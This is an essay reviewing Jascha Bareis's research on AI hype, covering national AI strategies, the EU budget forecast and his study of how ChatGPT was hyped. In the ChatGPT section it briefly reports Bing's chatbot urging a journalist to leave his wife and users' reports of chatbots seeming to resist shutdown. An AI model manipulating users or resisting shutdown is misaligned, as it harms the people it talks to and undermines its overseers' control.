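# Jascha Bareis on AI hype and technology assessment

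## Who Bareis is and what he means by hype

Jascha Bareis is a political scientist at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. He studies how exaggerated promises about technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), arise, spread and affect politics. *Jascha Bareis*, his profile at HIIG, the Berlin internet institute where he was an associated researcher, lists degrees from Maastricht, Frankfurt and Darmstadt and a doctorate from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. According to an older HIIG profile, he worked at Karlsruhe's Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis on an AI policy project for the German research ministry. His dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), contains five papers, most of them on how governments talk about civil and military AI. In it, he argues that scholars have neglected hype as a concept. He also belongs to a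 hype studies group that began at a science studies conference in 2024. According to Human-IST's *Multi-Author paper out* (2026), Vassilis Galanos and Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves invited a panel there with the aim of writing a joint paper. The group held its first conference in Barcelona in September 2025. Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and 19 others, including Bareis, published the paper, *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, in 2026.

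Technology assessment, the field Bareis worked in at Karlsruhe, studies the likely consequences of a technology in order to advise parliaments and the public. The German Bundestag, for example, has an office for it. An assessor might write several scenarios for a new technology so that politicians can discuss how they would act in each before they commit money to one. The field at first claimed to offer neutral expertise. By Bareis's account, it later opened itself to public debate, and critics inside it now call the old neutrality a myth. Bareis himself objects that technology assessors treat the state as if it were a parliament open to argument. A government also wants economic growth, re-election and military strength, and it has to obey a constitution. Following the political scientist Claus Offe, Bareis holds that governments can manage the conflicts among these aims but never settle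 them. He found a good deal of advertising in the national AI strategies he studied, and advisers will misread it if they assume that ministers are weighing evidence.

His other tools come from science and technology studies. The sociology of expectations examines how statements about a technology's future guide action and attract money in the present. *Technology hypes*, the 2023 introduction by Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon to a special issue of the technology assessment journal TATuP, gives an example from nanotechnology, where scientists rejected certain visions among themselves but still used them to win funding and legitimacy from politicians. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a desirable society that people hope to reach through a technology, often with state support. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in a comparison of nuclear power in the United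 States and South Korea. A statement is performative when it helps to bring about what it describes, as when a forecast that a start-up will dominate its market attracts the investors who pay for its growth. Lock-in occurs when earlier promises and spending make it hard to change course. For example, a ministry that has promised air taxis and paid for the landing sites has reasons to ignore evidence that the batteries are too heavy.

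### From Powers's definition to his own

Bareis starts from a definition by Devon Powers, a communication scholar who took many of her examples from pop music. *Notes on Hype* (Powers, 2012) defines hype as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion" that ends in a "crisis of value". Circulation means that a message reaches many audiences in a short time and changes as it spreads. Promotion includes advertising and press releases, but also talk that only looks like promotion, such as an admiring review. Value can be money, reputation or attention. One of her cases is the Florida band The Black Kids, who played a small festival in late summer 2007. By October, bloggers, the *Village Voice* and the music site Pitchfork had acclaimed them on the strength of four recorded songs, although they had no record contract. Then a writer on a prominent music blog demanded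 an end to the hype around a band he thought was half-formed.

In *Ask Me Anything*, an article about the rise of ChatGPT, Bareis (2026) calls hype "a social dynamic created through emotional staging and circulation". The circulated promise, that something will gain in value, looks commendable but is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Bareis keeps the idea of circulation from Powers and adds emotional staging, along with a charge of opportunism against "hypers", his term for the people and organisations that start or drive a hype. Because he requires the promise to be implausible, he locates the failure in the promise itself, whereas Powers located it at the end, when anticipation cannot deliver. An observer can therefore call something hype before anybody has been disappointed, but has to know in advance what the technology will not do.

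Bareis leaves the crisis out of his version because, he argues, someone always profits from a hype, even as it fades, since money changes hands and "never gets burned". He overstates his difference from Powers. He has her writing of a "loss of value", but her phrase was a crisis of value, and she allowed that hype can raise a reputation as well as taint it. His economic argument also overlooks wasted resources. When a project fails, the supplier keeps the fee, but the years engineers spent on it and the electricity it used are gone. Still, he is right to ask who profits, a question that accounts of hype focused on the crash tend to leave out.

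### How a hype works

The components of the concept come mostly from the 2023 introduction. People who hype a technology begin with language, using superlatives, comparisons with past breakthroughs and ideas borrowed from science fiction. Others pass these stories on because they are exciting. Bareis and colleagues think a vivid scenario can help specialists and citizens think about a technology together. But they worry that drama lets listeners skip asking whether a claim is true, and that social media platforms spread dramatic claims further.

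Hypers add urgency to excitement by claiming that the opportune moment to act, which classical rhetoric calls *kairos*, has arrived and will soon pass. This argument appeals to opportunity cost, the value of the chance one gives up by waiting, and it can persuade people who have never checked how large the chance is. It also leads them to forget earlier promises that failed and to stop discussing slower or less technical alternatives.

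Impression management, a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman, means controlling what an audience sees. Goffman distinguished the "front region", where people perform, from the backstage, where they prepare. The launch of a new iPhone and a promotional show for air taxis are both front-region performances that highlight some expectations and hide others. Using buzzwords is another form of impression management. A laboratory that puts "nano", "smart" or "AI" in a project title reaches a wider public, even if its members know that nobody agrees on what the word means.

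Bareis writes that a hyper alone cannot cause a hype, because others have to spread the promise. He describes this audience as a "complicit collaborator" that includes the journalists who cover the promise, the users who share it, and the investors and analysts who find that they can make a living from it. Drawing on Roland Barthes's work on myth, he adds that the audience also has a psychological motive, because a golden future offers a moment's escape from a dull or contradictory present.

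Bareis defines hype as the work of opportunists, but he describes much of society as taking part in it, including people who sincerely believe what they repeat. He is aware of this tension and combines two senses of hype that Carla Alvial-Palavicino and Kornelia Konrad distinguish: strategic exaggeration and a movement of expectations through society. Anyone who applies his concept to a case therefore has to say who acted strategically and who was caught up in the expectations, and evidence that someone acted strategically is much harder to get.

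Bareis distinguishes hype from a vision or an imaginary by how long it lasts and what its promoters want. Imaginaries are a lasting cultural background, whereas hypers draw attention to single peak achievements for a limited time. In the TATuP issue, Meunier and Herzog treat precision medicine as a long-lived imaginary, and the enthusiasm for particular advances in AI and in omics (the large-scale measurement of genes and other molecules) as shorter hypes within it. Someone who proposes a vision invites others to consider a future, while a hyper uses the future to gain attention, followers and investment, which Bareis calls "future capture". In practice, hype and imaginaries overlap. In his dissertation, Bareis reads national AI strategies as imaginaries but also calls the governments behind them hypers, so a document can apparently be an imaginary in its content and hype in how it presents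 that content.

### Why hypers are not liars

Bareis likens hypers to bullshitters, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, and is careful not to accuse them of lying. A bullshitter picks or makes up statements to suit his purpose without caring whether they are true, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. If this is right, it explains why fact-checking so rarely ends a hype, since a hyper who doesn't care whether a claim was true can simply move on to the next one.

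Bareis also quotes Frankfurt's remark that a bullshitter need not get things wrong, which doesn't fit easily with his own definition of hype. Someone who carelessly made a reasonable forecast would be bullshitting but not hyping, because the definition requires an implausible promise. Bareis also argues that criticism based on evidence and plausibility misses what hype is, yet his definition requires somebody to judge plausibility. The 2023 introduction offers little help with that judgement. In it, Bareis and colleagues pass on the suggestion that no checklist exists for deciding when talk about the future becomes inappropriate, and that people can only train a "virtue of proportionality".

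Calling hypers indifferent to truth is also a claim about their state of mind, and some field evidence bears on it. At a conference panel convened by Galanos and Belsunces (*Critical Hype Studies*, 2025), Michelle Venetucci of Yale presented ethnographic research from Silicon Valley between 2022 and 2024. The start-up founders she followed kept changing their claims as they searched for a product and a market that suited investors. Holding beliefs that loosely looks much like Frankfurt's indifference to truth. Venetucci, however, attributes it to how venture capital works, because founders follow the money to survive, and she warns against explaining the industry by the ideology of individuals. Her account is consistent with Bareis's description of the hypers' behaviour but weakens his emphasis on their character.

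### Disputes over the concept

The media scholar Peter Vasterman wanted a definition without moral judgement. In 2005 he defined a media hype as a wave of news that a single event sets off and that newsrooms' own routines then enlarge. He deliberately left out exaggeration because he thought researchers should be able to identify hype without proving that it was unwarranted or harmful, as they can with a rumour or a panic. Powers replied that his method still involves such a judgement, because the researcher must decide when journalists are "making news instead of reporting events". She also objected that advertisers and publicists produce hype too.

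Bareis agrees with Powers and goes further by making criticism part of the definition of hype. Two researchers who disagree completely about AI could still agree on whether a news wave as Vasterman defines it took place, though they could not agree on whether there was hype in Bareis's sense. But Vasterman's definition gives them no way to tell an empty promise from a real breakthrough that got heavy news coverage.

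People who build the technology use the word "hype" more loosely than either. At the same panel, Oksana Dorofeeva of Aarhus University reported on interviews with 43 academics and industry professionals who train machine-learning models. They thought hype could do good or harm, and disapproved only of those who "overhype". Dorofeeva infers that they were judging claims about the technology against what they believed was its true value.

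A separate dispute concerns the best-known picture of hype, the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle". The curve rises from an initial trigger to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Its promoters recommend it for prediction as well as description. Rip (2006), in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, used the term "folk theory" for such generalisations, which practitioners draw from experience to guide their next steps. *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006) quotes him as saying that these ideas are "not necessarily systematically checked". *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on the nanotechnology blog Soft Machines, sums up his view of the Gartner curve as a plausible story that passes for an empirical finding.

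Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes a writer who went through every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve. The writer suggests that people believe it does because they misremember how technologies came into use. So a peak in enthusiasm for AI is not evidence that a slump is coming, nor is a slump evidence that a useful plateau will follow. Bareis and colleagues side with Rip, although they describe hype as a rise in attention and confidence followed by a fall. Bareis's 2026 definition leaves out the fall, so it does not depend on the curve.

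### How researchers study hype

The simplest method is to count the newspaper articles, social media posts, citations or patent applications about a technology over time. Researchers can use these counts to date the rise and fall of attention quite well, but not to judge whether the attention was deserved.

Word lists measure exaggeration more directly. Researchers choose promotional terms and measure how often they occur in a large body of text. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte did this for positive and negative words in medical abstracts from 1974 to 2014. The method can show that scientists' language has become more promotional, but not whether a finding described as "novel" is new. Kari and colleagues combined both approaches in a study of a Finnish newspaper's coverage of small nuclear reactors, tracing how the topic gained prominence, how proponents hyped it and how critics eventually rebutted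 the promises. Bareis and colleagues had hoped for more computational work of this sort in their special issue but received hardly any.

Bareis mostly uses discourse analysis, the close reading of texts for metaphors, motifs and narratives. It is the right method for showing how someone builds a promise and whom they cast as the hero. The results depend heavily on which texts the researcher selects, though, and reading a chief executive's blog post can't show what the executive believed or how readers interpreted it.

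For that, researchers need interviews and long observation. *Appendix Research Design and Methods*, in the book *After Hype*, describes more than a decade of fieldwork among industry analysts, including observation of briefings largely closed to outsiders. Such work can compare the front region with the backstage, which is necessary to assess Bareis's charge of opportunism. It is slow, covers few people, and depends on access that the most powerful hypers have little reason to grant.

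## How government promises steer AI funding and policy

Governments have been issuing national AI strategies since 2016, and Bareis uses them as his main evidence that states produce hype too. In *Talking AI into Being* (2021), he and Christian Katzenbach, a media scholar at the University of Bremen, examined 14 strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. They call a strategy a hybrid because a government uses the same text to sketch a future, allocate money and announce rules.

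### One argument in four countries

Bareis and Katzenbach included any document that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially issued as an AI strategy, provided it contained some policy measures. They added one from the new Biden administration. The documents range from China's Next Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 to a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The researchers read them all closely without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes, and then worked out how the themes fit together as an argument.

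They found much the same story in all four countries. In this story, AI is coming whatever anybody does, either as a break with history or as the next in a line of industrial revolutions. The country needs it because rivals are racing for it and prosperity and security depend on it. Nobody knows yet whether the results will be good or bad, so national leaders must step in.

In France, Macron supplied most of the steps himself in a speech at the Collège de France in March 2018. He said that the AI revolution "is happening today" and that "we have to choose". The case for necessity came from a report his government had commissioned from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, who thought it "vital" to exploit the strengths of the French economy. Macron then warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. Finally, he said "you can count on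 me" and presented himself as the leader who would build the renaissance Europe needed.

Bareis and Katzenbach say that the end of this argument contradicts its beginning, because leaders have nothing left to decide if AI sweeps over society like a force of nature. They think the contradiction suits politicians, who can treat the adoption of AI as settled and still claim credit for guiding it. A more charitable reading is that a French president can consistently make both claims, because France cannot stop American and Chinese companies from developing AI but can decide how French hospitals use it.

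Their selection also omits the Obama administration's strategic plan for AI research from October 2016, which seems to meet the study's criteria. Three years earlier, in *Global AI race*, Bareis and Katzenbach had described this plan and two other Obama administration reports as thorough and backed by data. Leaving out the more sober American documents makes the four governments look more alike than they were.

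The governments wanted AI for quite different purposes. The 2021 study mentions "massive resources" without giving a sum, so the figures in this table come from the 2018 article.

| Country | What the government wanted AI for | Sums in the 2018 article |
|---|---|---|
| France | Human flourishing, especially in health and transport, with the state in charge | €1.5 billion during Macron's term |
| United States | Free enterprise, American workers, military advantage | $1.1 billion for unclassified research in 2015, with a rise of over 40% since; $7.4 billion from the Pentagon for AI, big data and cloud computing |
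| China | Economic growth and social order under party control | A $2.1 billion research park in Beijing; targets for the AI market of €18.7 billion by 2020 and €130 billion by 2030 |
| Germany | Manufacturing, within ethical and constitutional limits | None |

These figures measure different things. Macron announced a spending plan, the Chinese targets are for the size of an industry, and the Pentagon's total includes a lot of ordinary computing. Nobody could use them to rank the four countries or to judge whether the spending was large relative to its goals.

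### From promise to lock-in

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that national AI strategies help to bring about the futures they describe. To see how this might work, suppose a health minister announces that AI will relieve a shortage of nurses. Companies and voters now expect her to deliver, so she has to pursue what was previously only an option. She pays for research centres and pilot projects, whose staff and suppliers come to depend on the programme. Her reputation also depends on it, so she has a reason to keep funding it even if the pilots disappoint. A colleague who would rather raise nurses' wages now has to argue against a programme that already has a budget and the minister's support.

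People may also stop considering alternatives. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the legal scholar Julia Powles, who complains that the aim is always to fix an AI system and never to use a different system, or none. The 2023 special issue includes a similar case from outside AI. According to Bareis and colleagues' summary, Arora and Sarkar describe how promoters of blockchain in India presented land rights mainly as a problem of corruption and poor record-keeping. This left out most of what makes Indian land tenure difficult, including the harm that a new system of titles could do to marginalised groups.

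Bareis and Katzenbach's claim about lock-in is more cautious than their paper's title. They write that path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects", and they expect resistance, patent disputes and changes of government along the way. But their method cannot establish the claim, because lock-in concerns funding and regulation, and they chose to analyse the structure of the governments' argument and paid less attention to both. A policy text can show how a government justified its spending, but not whether it would have spent less with plainer wording.

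An obvious rival explanation appears in their own 2018 article. They wrote that governments began to publish strategies after five years of progress in deep neural networks and a rush of business interest. Those two developments could have produced both the rhetoric and the money. The American figures fit this explanation quite well, since the rise in research spending starts from 2015, before any of the American documents in the study existed.

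The French case fits poorly with the idea that a promise turns into a requirement, because Macron could evidently adopt the grand story about AI without many of the obligations that came with it. Villani proposed four priority sectors, but Macron took up only health and transport. He also did not take up the proposal for a public laboratory to study how AI would change work. Bareis and Katzenbach called the gap between the report and the government's commitments "striking".

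For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 22 European strategies, observed three drafting committees over six months and conducted three interviews. They found that drafters used rhetoric strategically and wrote for the wider public as well as for policymakers. In the finished strategies, governments attach social values to AI, link it to national identity, and set fear against hope to create urgency. The evidence about the drafting process, which Bareis's own study lacks, supports his view that governments stage their promises deliberately, but it does not show that the drafters disbelieved them. Bucher and colleagues also say that they cannot trace effects on anyone's behaviour from policy texts.

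A proper test of the mechanism would compare budgets before and after a strategy, and include countries with similar industries whose governments promised less. The strongest evidence of lock-in would be a programme that missed its own targets but kept its funding, because a government responding only to technical progress would have cut it.

A national strategy also hides disagreement within the country. In 40 interviews, AI specialists in Germany, the United States and China described competing visions of AI within each country. German government bodies and industry associations talked about a race for digital sovereignty, while academics took the lead in describing AI as a tool that humans must control. In China, whose government wrote the most confident plan of the four, specialists complained about dependence on foreign chips and about investors who wanted quick returns. The researchers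 interviewed no journalists or campaign groups in China, so they may have missed sharper criticism.

One Chinese specialist in these interviews recalled being told, after studying in Britain, that he might as well stay abroad if his business was not about AI, because the government supported only AI and semiconductors. This is one anecdote, but it concerns a real decision about where to work and on what. In Germany and China, companies had adopted visions that came from the government. American companies, however, were lobbying for the race themselves, so the US government may have been repeating their promises as much as making its own.

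### Researchers who need the money

Scientists compete for the funds that such strategies release, and some use promises they privately doubt, as the nanotechnologists in the 2023 introduction did. Bareis and colleagues add an economic explanation from Kean Birch, who sees a major driving force in the hope of raising the value of research assets such as laboratory equipment, networks and specialist knowledge. A laboratory could therefore profit from hype even if the promised application never arrived.

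*Handling the hype* (Züger, Kuper and colleagues, 2023) uses interviews and case studies to examine people who develop AI for public purposes. These practitioners saw the hype as a chance to get better funding and support, but they also criticised it openly. They worried that the funding would be unreliable and wanted to put the needs of society first.

That worry is hard to reconcile with lock-in. If ministers could not easily withdraw from their promises, the projects that depend on them would have little to fear. Both could be true if governments commit themselves to AI in general but can easily drop individual projects when a new application becomes fashionable. Lock-in would then protect the large institutes and their suppliers, while small public-interest groups would face most of the risk. Neither study has tested this explanation.

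Scientists respond to official promises, but they can also influence them. Roberson and colleagues, also in the special issue, examined national strategies for quantum technology and concluded that scientists, politicians and industry had shaped the discussion together. They propose replacing the single rise and fall of Gartner's curve with a "hype helix", in which the same promises return repeatedly. If AI policy works similarly, it makes little sense to ask whether governments or researchers started the hype.

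### Self-aware weapons and human reasoning

Official claims about AI can influence definitions as well as budgets. In April 2018, at talks on autonomous weapons held in Geneva under a United Nations convention on conventional arms, the German delegation stated that the ability to learn and "develop self-awareness" was an indispensable attribute of an autonomous weapon. Bareis treats this as mystification by people who should have known better. No weapon was self-aware, so a treaty that used the German definition would have covered nothing, not even a drone that selected and attacked targets by itself.

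Bareis reports that the delegations could not agree on whether autonomous weapons already existed or were science fiction. Russia complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". Bareis thinks that some officials did not understand the technology and that some states were pursuing strategic interests, but he doesn't establish which was true of Germany. The difference matters because a technical briefing helps a delegate who is confused, but not one who benefits from the confusion. The German statement also doesn't quite fit his later definition of hype, since the Germans were not promising anything of value. Their inflated picture of AI would have narrowed regulation, whether or not they intended it to.

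Seven years later, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2025) used a forecast about AI to argue for a more flexible EU budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, according to the transcript from EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. She wanted more flexibility because the EU had allocated 90% of the current budget in advance.

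In November, 73 scientists objected that the Commission President had relied on technology executives' marketing rather than scientific evidence, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They asked her to retract the claim and, as RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports, to examine what companies say about their products and seek impartial evidence. A week later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number of signatories above 200.

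The sentence mattered partly because of von der Leyen's speaking position, the standing that gets a person heard and believed. When the Commission's president repeats a sales forecast, it becomes an official expectation. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, a joint interview with Bareis published by Tech Policy Press, a colleague of his stresses that few people can influence how regulators think about technology.

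The signatories had a good case about her sources, but it is less clear whether the forecast itself was hype. A prediction from an interested party can still be close to the truth, and AI has advanced so much since the letter that this one now looks far less implausible. Under Bareis's definition, that would count against calling it hype, however carelessly she adopted the forecast.

The forecast also probably did not change the budget. To argue for flexibility, von der Leyen needed only to say that nobody can predict technology seven years ahead. The Commission later proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which she called "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. But she already wanted flexibility because the old budget was too rigid, and she would probably have asked for it without mentioning AI.

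Hype may also have shifted European policy more broadly. In *European AI FOMO*, Bieker and Nolan (2026) describe how the Commission turned away within a year from its ambition to set rules for the world and to put fundamental rights first. They name fear of missing out on AI as a major force behind the shift, alongside worries about competitiveness and security. The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 von der Leyen urged businesses to advance in AI to make up for Europe's lost economic power. Her argument from necessity resembles the one in the 2018 strategies.

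The European evidence for lock-in is mixed. The Commission had staked its reputation on regulation and changed course anyway, much as the Trump administration had dropped the ethical questions in Obama's reports. But the conviction that a country must compete in AI has lasted much longer than any particular plan for governing it. Bareis would see this persistence as a closing of the debate, though leaders might also have kept the conviction because AI turned out to matter.

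### Advising a government that hypes

Arguing about exaggeration can distract from what a government wants to do. Liberal Currents' *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* makes this objection on the grounds that calling something hype is essentially a technical claim that it will not work, and technical claims are a poor way to settle political questions. The Chinese plan's drafters, for example, expected AI to detect changes in the psychology of groups in order to maintain social stability. Citizens have more to fear if that technology works than if it fails and the plan turns out to be hype.

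Bareis partly explains what governments want with a theory of the state taken from Claus Offe. In a book from the early 1970s, Offe divided society into political, economic and normative subsystems, each with its own logic, so that a solution in one creates a problem in another. For instance, if a government opens up user data to help AI start-ups, it conflicts with the German constitutional court's rulings on informational self-determination. Bareis therefore objects to technology assessors' faith in open-minded politicians. He is equally sceptical of colleagues who want to democratise the economy, because a company run by its workers would still face international competition on price.

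This also helps explain why governments hype AI. Bareis argues that a bold promise attracts investment and makes leaders look visionary, and that its vagueness helps them gloss over conflicts between values. A minister who promises "trustworthy AI" can please both companies and privacy campaigners until officials have to write the rules. The Trump administration's early policy fits this account. It promised to remove barriers to AI but also committed $200 million in grants to technical education, to which industry added $300 million. Bareis and Katzenbach found this slightly contradictory in 2018. In Offe's terms, the policy was a way to pursue growth without losing voters who feared for their jobs.

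The theory explains less about why governments differ. The Obama and Trump administrations faced much the same pressures from industry, the military and the electorate, but they wrote very different documents. Because the theory treats every policy as the management of contradictions, it fits both documents and could not have predicted either. It is more useful for warning advisers about the pressures on the people they brief.

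Bareis and his co-authors still recommend scenario-building to those people, and want them to consider each possible future from the perspective of different groups, including those who are rarely heard. This helps organisations understand one another and plan together. It also gives officials their own strategy, so they don't have to follow every promise that attracts attention. For the EU budget, officials might have compared a future where AI approached human reasoning in 2026 with one where that took until 2040. A flexible reserve makes sense in both, but a large fixed commitment to one kind of AI might not.

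It is unclear whether scenarios can work on a government that itself hypes AI. Bareis and colleagues list the benefits of scenarios without citing a case in which one changed a minister's mind, and his dissertation gives reasons for doubt. He compares technology assessment for parliaments to one piece on a chessboard full of other players. A minister who has already promised an AI breakthrough can commission scenarios that all assume one, or publish a balanced set and ignore it. Scenarios also would not have changed the German delegation's position in Geneva if it wanted a definition that no weapon could meet.

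Scenario-building is more likely to work when the minister does not control it. An office that serves a whole parliament also advises the opposition, whose members gain from exposing a weak promise. A budget committee could demand scenarios before it approves any money, and ask the ministry to state in advance which results would make it stop. The method would then draw on the conflicts of interest that Offe described rather than depend on open-minded ministers.

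## How ChatGPT was hyped, and what Bareis says chatbots can do

Bareis's main study of hype outside government, *Ask Me Anything*, concerns ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to predict and generate more. Bareis asks what triggered the frenzy around such chatbots and what kept it going. He submitted the article in September 2024, and it came out in the *International Journal of Communication* in early 2026, according to Human-IST's *New paper with IJoC* (2026). The technology changed a great deal between those dates, which matters because he makes claims about what it can do.

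Bareis collected three kinds of material dating from November 2022 to August 2024. He looked at the websites of six chatbots (ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, IBM's WatsonX and Mistral's Le Chat) and used an internet archive to see how the pages had changed. He read what 17 prominent men had written or said about chatbots. Most of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, run or fund technology companies, but he also included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He also searched the *New York Times* for "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "chatbot", and narrowed 866 results down to 86 articles, mainly about what chatbots could do.

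He coded this material by his usual close reading, which here included the design of the websites, and looked especially for theatrical techniques. He assembled the results into a story with four "building blocks": strategic ignorance, the weird and eerie, the battle, and crossing the line of the normal, which covers talk of apocalypse and salvation.

### Knowledge, alarm and battle

Bareis uses "strategic ignorance" to mean that companies presented language models as if they were stores of knowledge. OpenAI's landing page had the line "Ask me anything!" and listed all kinds of subjects ChatGPT could help with. Meta's page used almost the same words. But at first ChatGPT could not look anything up. It generated answers from statistical patterns in text that OpenAI had scraped from the internet in 2021. The chat format added to the impression of knowledge, because people readily see a mind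 behind a machine that replies to them. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was struck by how intimately people responded to it.

Bareis mentions in a footnote that the pages for Gemini, WatsonX and Le Chat, half of his sample, were more sober and avoided human-like features and exaggerated promises. Google, IBM and Mistral were selling similar products, so a company could evidently enter this market without a page like OpenAI's. This supports his view that OpenAI and Meta chose how to present their chatbots, but it weakens his complaint that providers in general failed to make the limits clear. "Ask me anything" also invites questions without promising correct answers. To show that the ignorance was strategic, he would need evidence of what the companies' staff knew and discussed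 when they designed the pages.

The second theme is alarm at how uncanny chatbots seemed. A few days after the release, Musk wrote: "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI." In February 2023 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a long exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot that included messages urging him to leave his wife for it. Other users reported chatbots that seemed to refuse to be shut down. Bareis argues that fear and admiration both made the technology look powerful, kept the story in the news, and pressured competitors and politicians to respond.

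This is plausible as an account of attention, but some of the alarming coverage was ordinary reporting. The Bing chatbot did generate those messages, and leaving them unreported would have helped Microsoft. One headline Bareis reproduces, from ten days after ChatGPT's release, is about whether readers can trust the new chatbots. The newspaper therefore raised the question of reliability very early, though in Bareis's account it mostly fed the excitement.

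The battle is competition between technology companies staged as a spectacle. Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and Google hurried out a rival chatbot. The *New York Times* used the phrase "arms race" in at least two headlines. Drawing on Guy Debord, a French critic of consumer society, Bareis compares readers to spectators in an arena who cannot influence the fight but help keep it going by taking sides emotionally.

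Bareis found that the newspaper used the battle metaphor more than the chief executives did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told it, "Sometimes I get concerned when people use the word 'race'", though a company that has fallen behind may have its own reasons for disliking the word. The finding fits badly with *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, in which Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025) insist that hype is "never accidental" and that technology companies and their chief executives craft it strategically. In this case, journalists who wanted readers did much of the crafting. The metaphor also described real competition. Hinton, then at Google, explained in one of the articles that the company could not let Bing take over from its search engine.

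### Limits of the study

Bareis chose the *New York Times* because it has almost 11 million subscribers and other media pick up its stories. But one American newspaper cannot represent television, tabloids or the press of other countries, and he himself draws on *The Atlantic* and *Business Insider* for the fears about schoolteachers and cheating students. He does not say how many of the 86 articles contain each theme, so readers have to trust his judgement that the newspaper preferred the battle metaphor, and they cannot tell how often its journalists were sceptical.

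The list of speakers has a similar weakness. Bareis describes his approach as network sampling and says that the men on the list tend to refer to one another, which exposes them as an elite network. But selecting people through their connections will always produce a network. Bareis named 19 men in a preprint of the article, then dropped Arvind Krishna of IBM, the investor Peter Thiel and the philosopher Toby Ord, and added the investor Marc Andreessen. The linguist Emily Bender, whose criticism of language models he cites, is in neither version. A hand-picked list can show how influential people talk, but not that they dominated the debate.

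Bareis acknowledges that he left out investment and share prices. This is a serious gap for a theory in which hypers make promises to attract money. His material shows what Altman and Musk said about chatbots, but not whether their statements attracted any.

The study also does not rule out that people were excited because ChatGPT was good. Bareis mentions BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and soon withdrew after it gave false answers. In his view, ChatGPT had the same faults, and OpenAI succeeded because it released the product anyway and shaped the public's first impression. But ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023, and many of them may have found it more useful or more fun than BlenderBot. Interviews with early users could help separate the two explanations.

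### His claims about language models

Bareis makes his most sweeping claim about the technology in the 2026 article. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. He concludes that a model's output is "always fictional" because every sentence comes from such predictions. He kept this claim in the published version, where he cites news from November 2025 and acknowledges in a footnote that many chatbots could search the web by then.

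In passages of his dissertation written in 2024, Bareis stated that ChatGPT fails at "the simplest arithmetic tasks". He relied on tests by Colin Fraser, who had a recent ChatGPT model play a simple number game and count things, and attributed the failures to language models working with probabilities. He also called the term "general purpose AI" a "misfit", arguing that AI systems are always specialized in their own domain and quickly fail outside it. In August 2025, he and Belsunces Gonçalves described artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) as a fiction that had been "repeatedly considered unachievable" through language models.

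He had historical reasons for doubt. In the dissertation, he recalls that in 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 Simon's colleague Marvin Minsky predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Given that record, a cautious observer in 2024 could reasonably discount the next bold forecast, though failed forecasts are weak evidence of what a particular kind of model cannot do.

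On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, users and developers of Lean certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and had run several separate proof checkers on it. These checks meant that nobody had to rely on the word of Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result.

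A Lean proof is text, and this one is true. The checking software guarantees its truth and the language model does not, as Bareis could reply, but the software only accepts or rejects a proof, and somebody has to find one first. If by "fictional" he only means that a model generates its text by prediction, then a correct proof can be fictional, and the word is no reason to distrust what a chatbot writes. His inference was already weak, because how a text is produced does not determine whether it is true. Weather services also calculate probabilities from past data, and their forecasts are often right.

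A test from October 2026 challenges the claims about arithmetic and narrow expertise. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is hard to guess, usually a number. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3, and 46 without web search. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. They ran the test only once per model, so another run might give a slightly different score.

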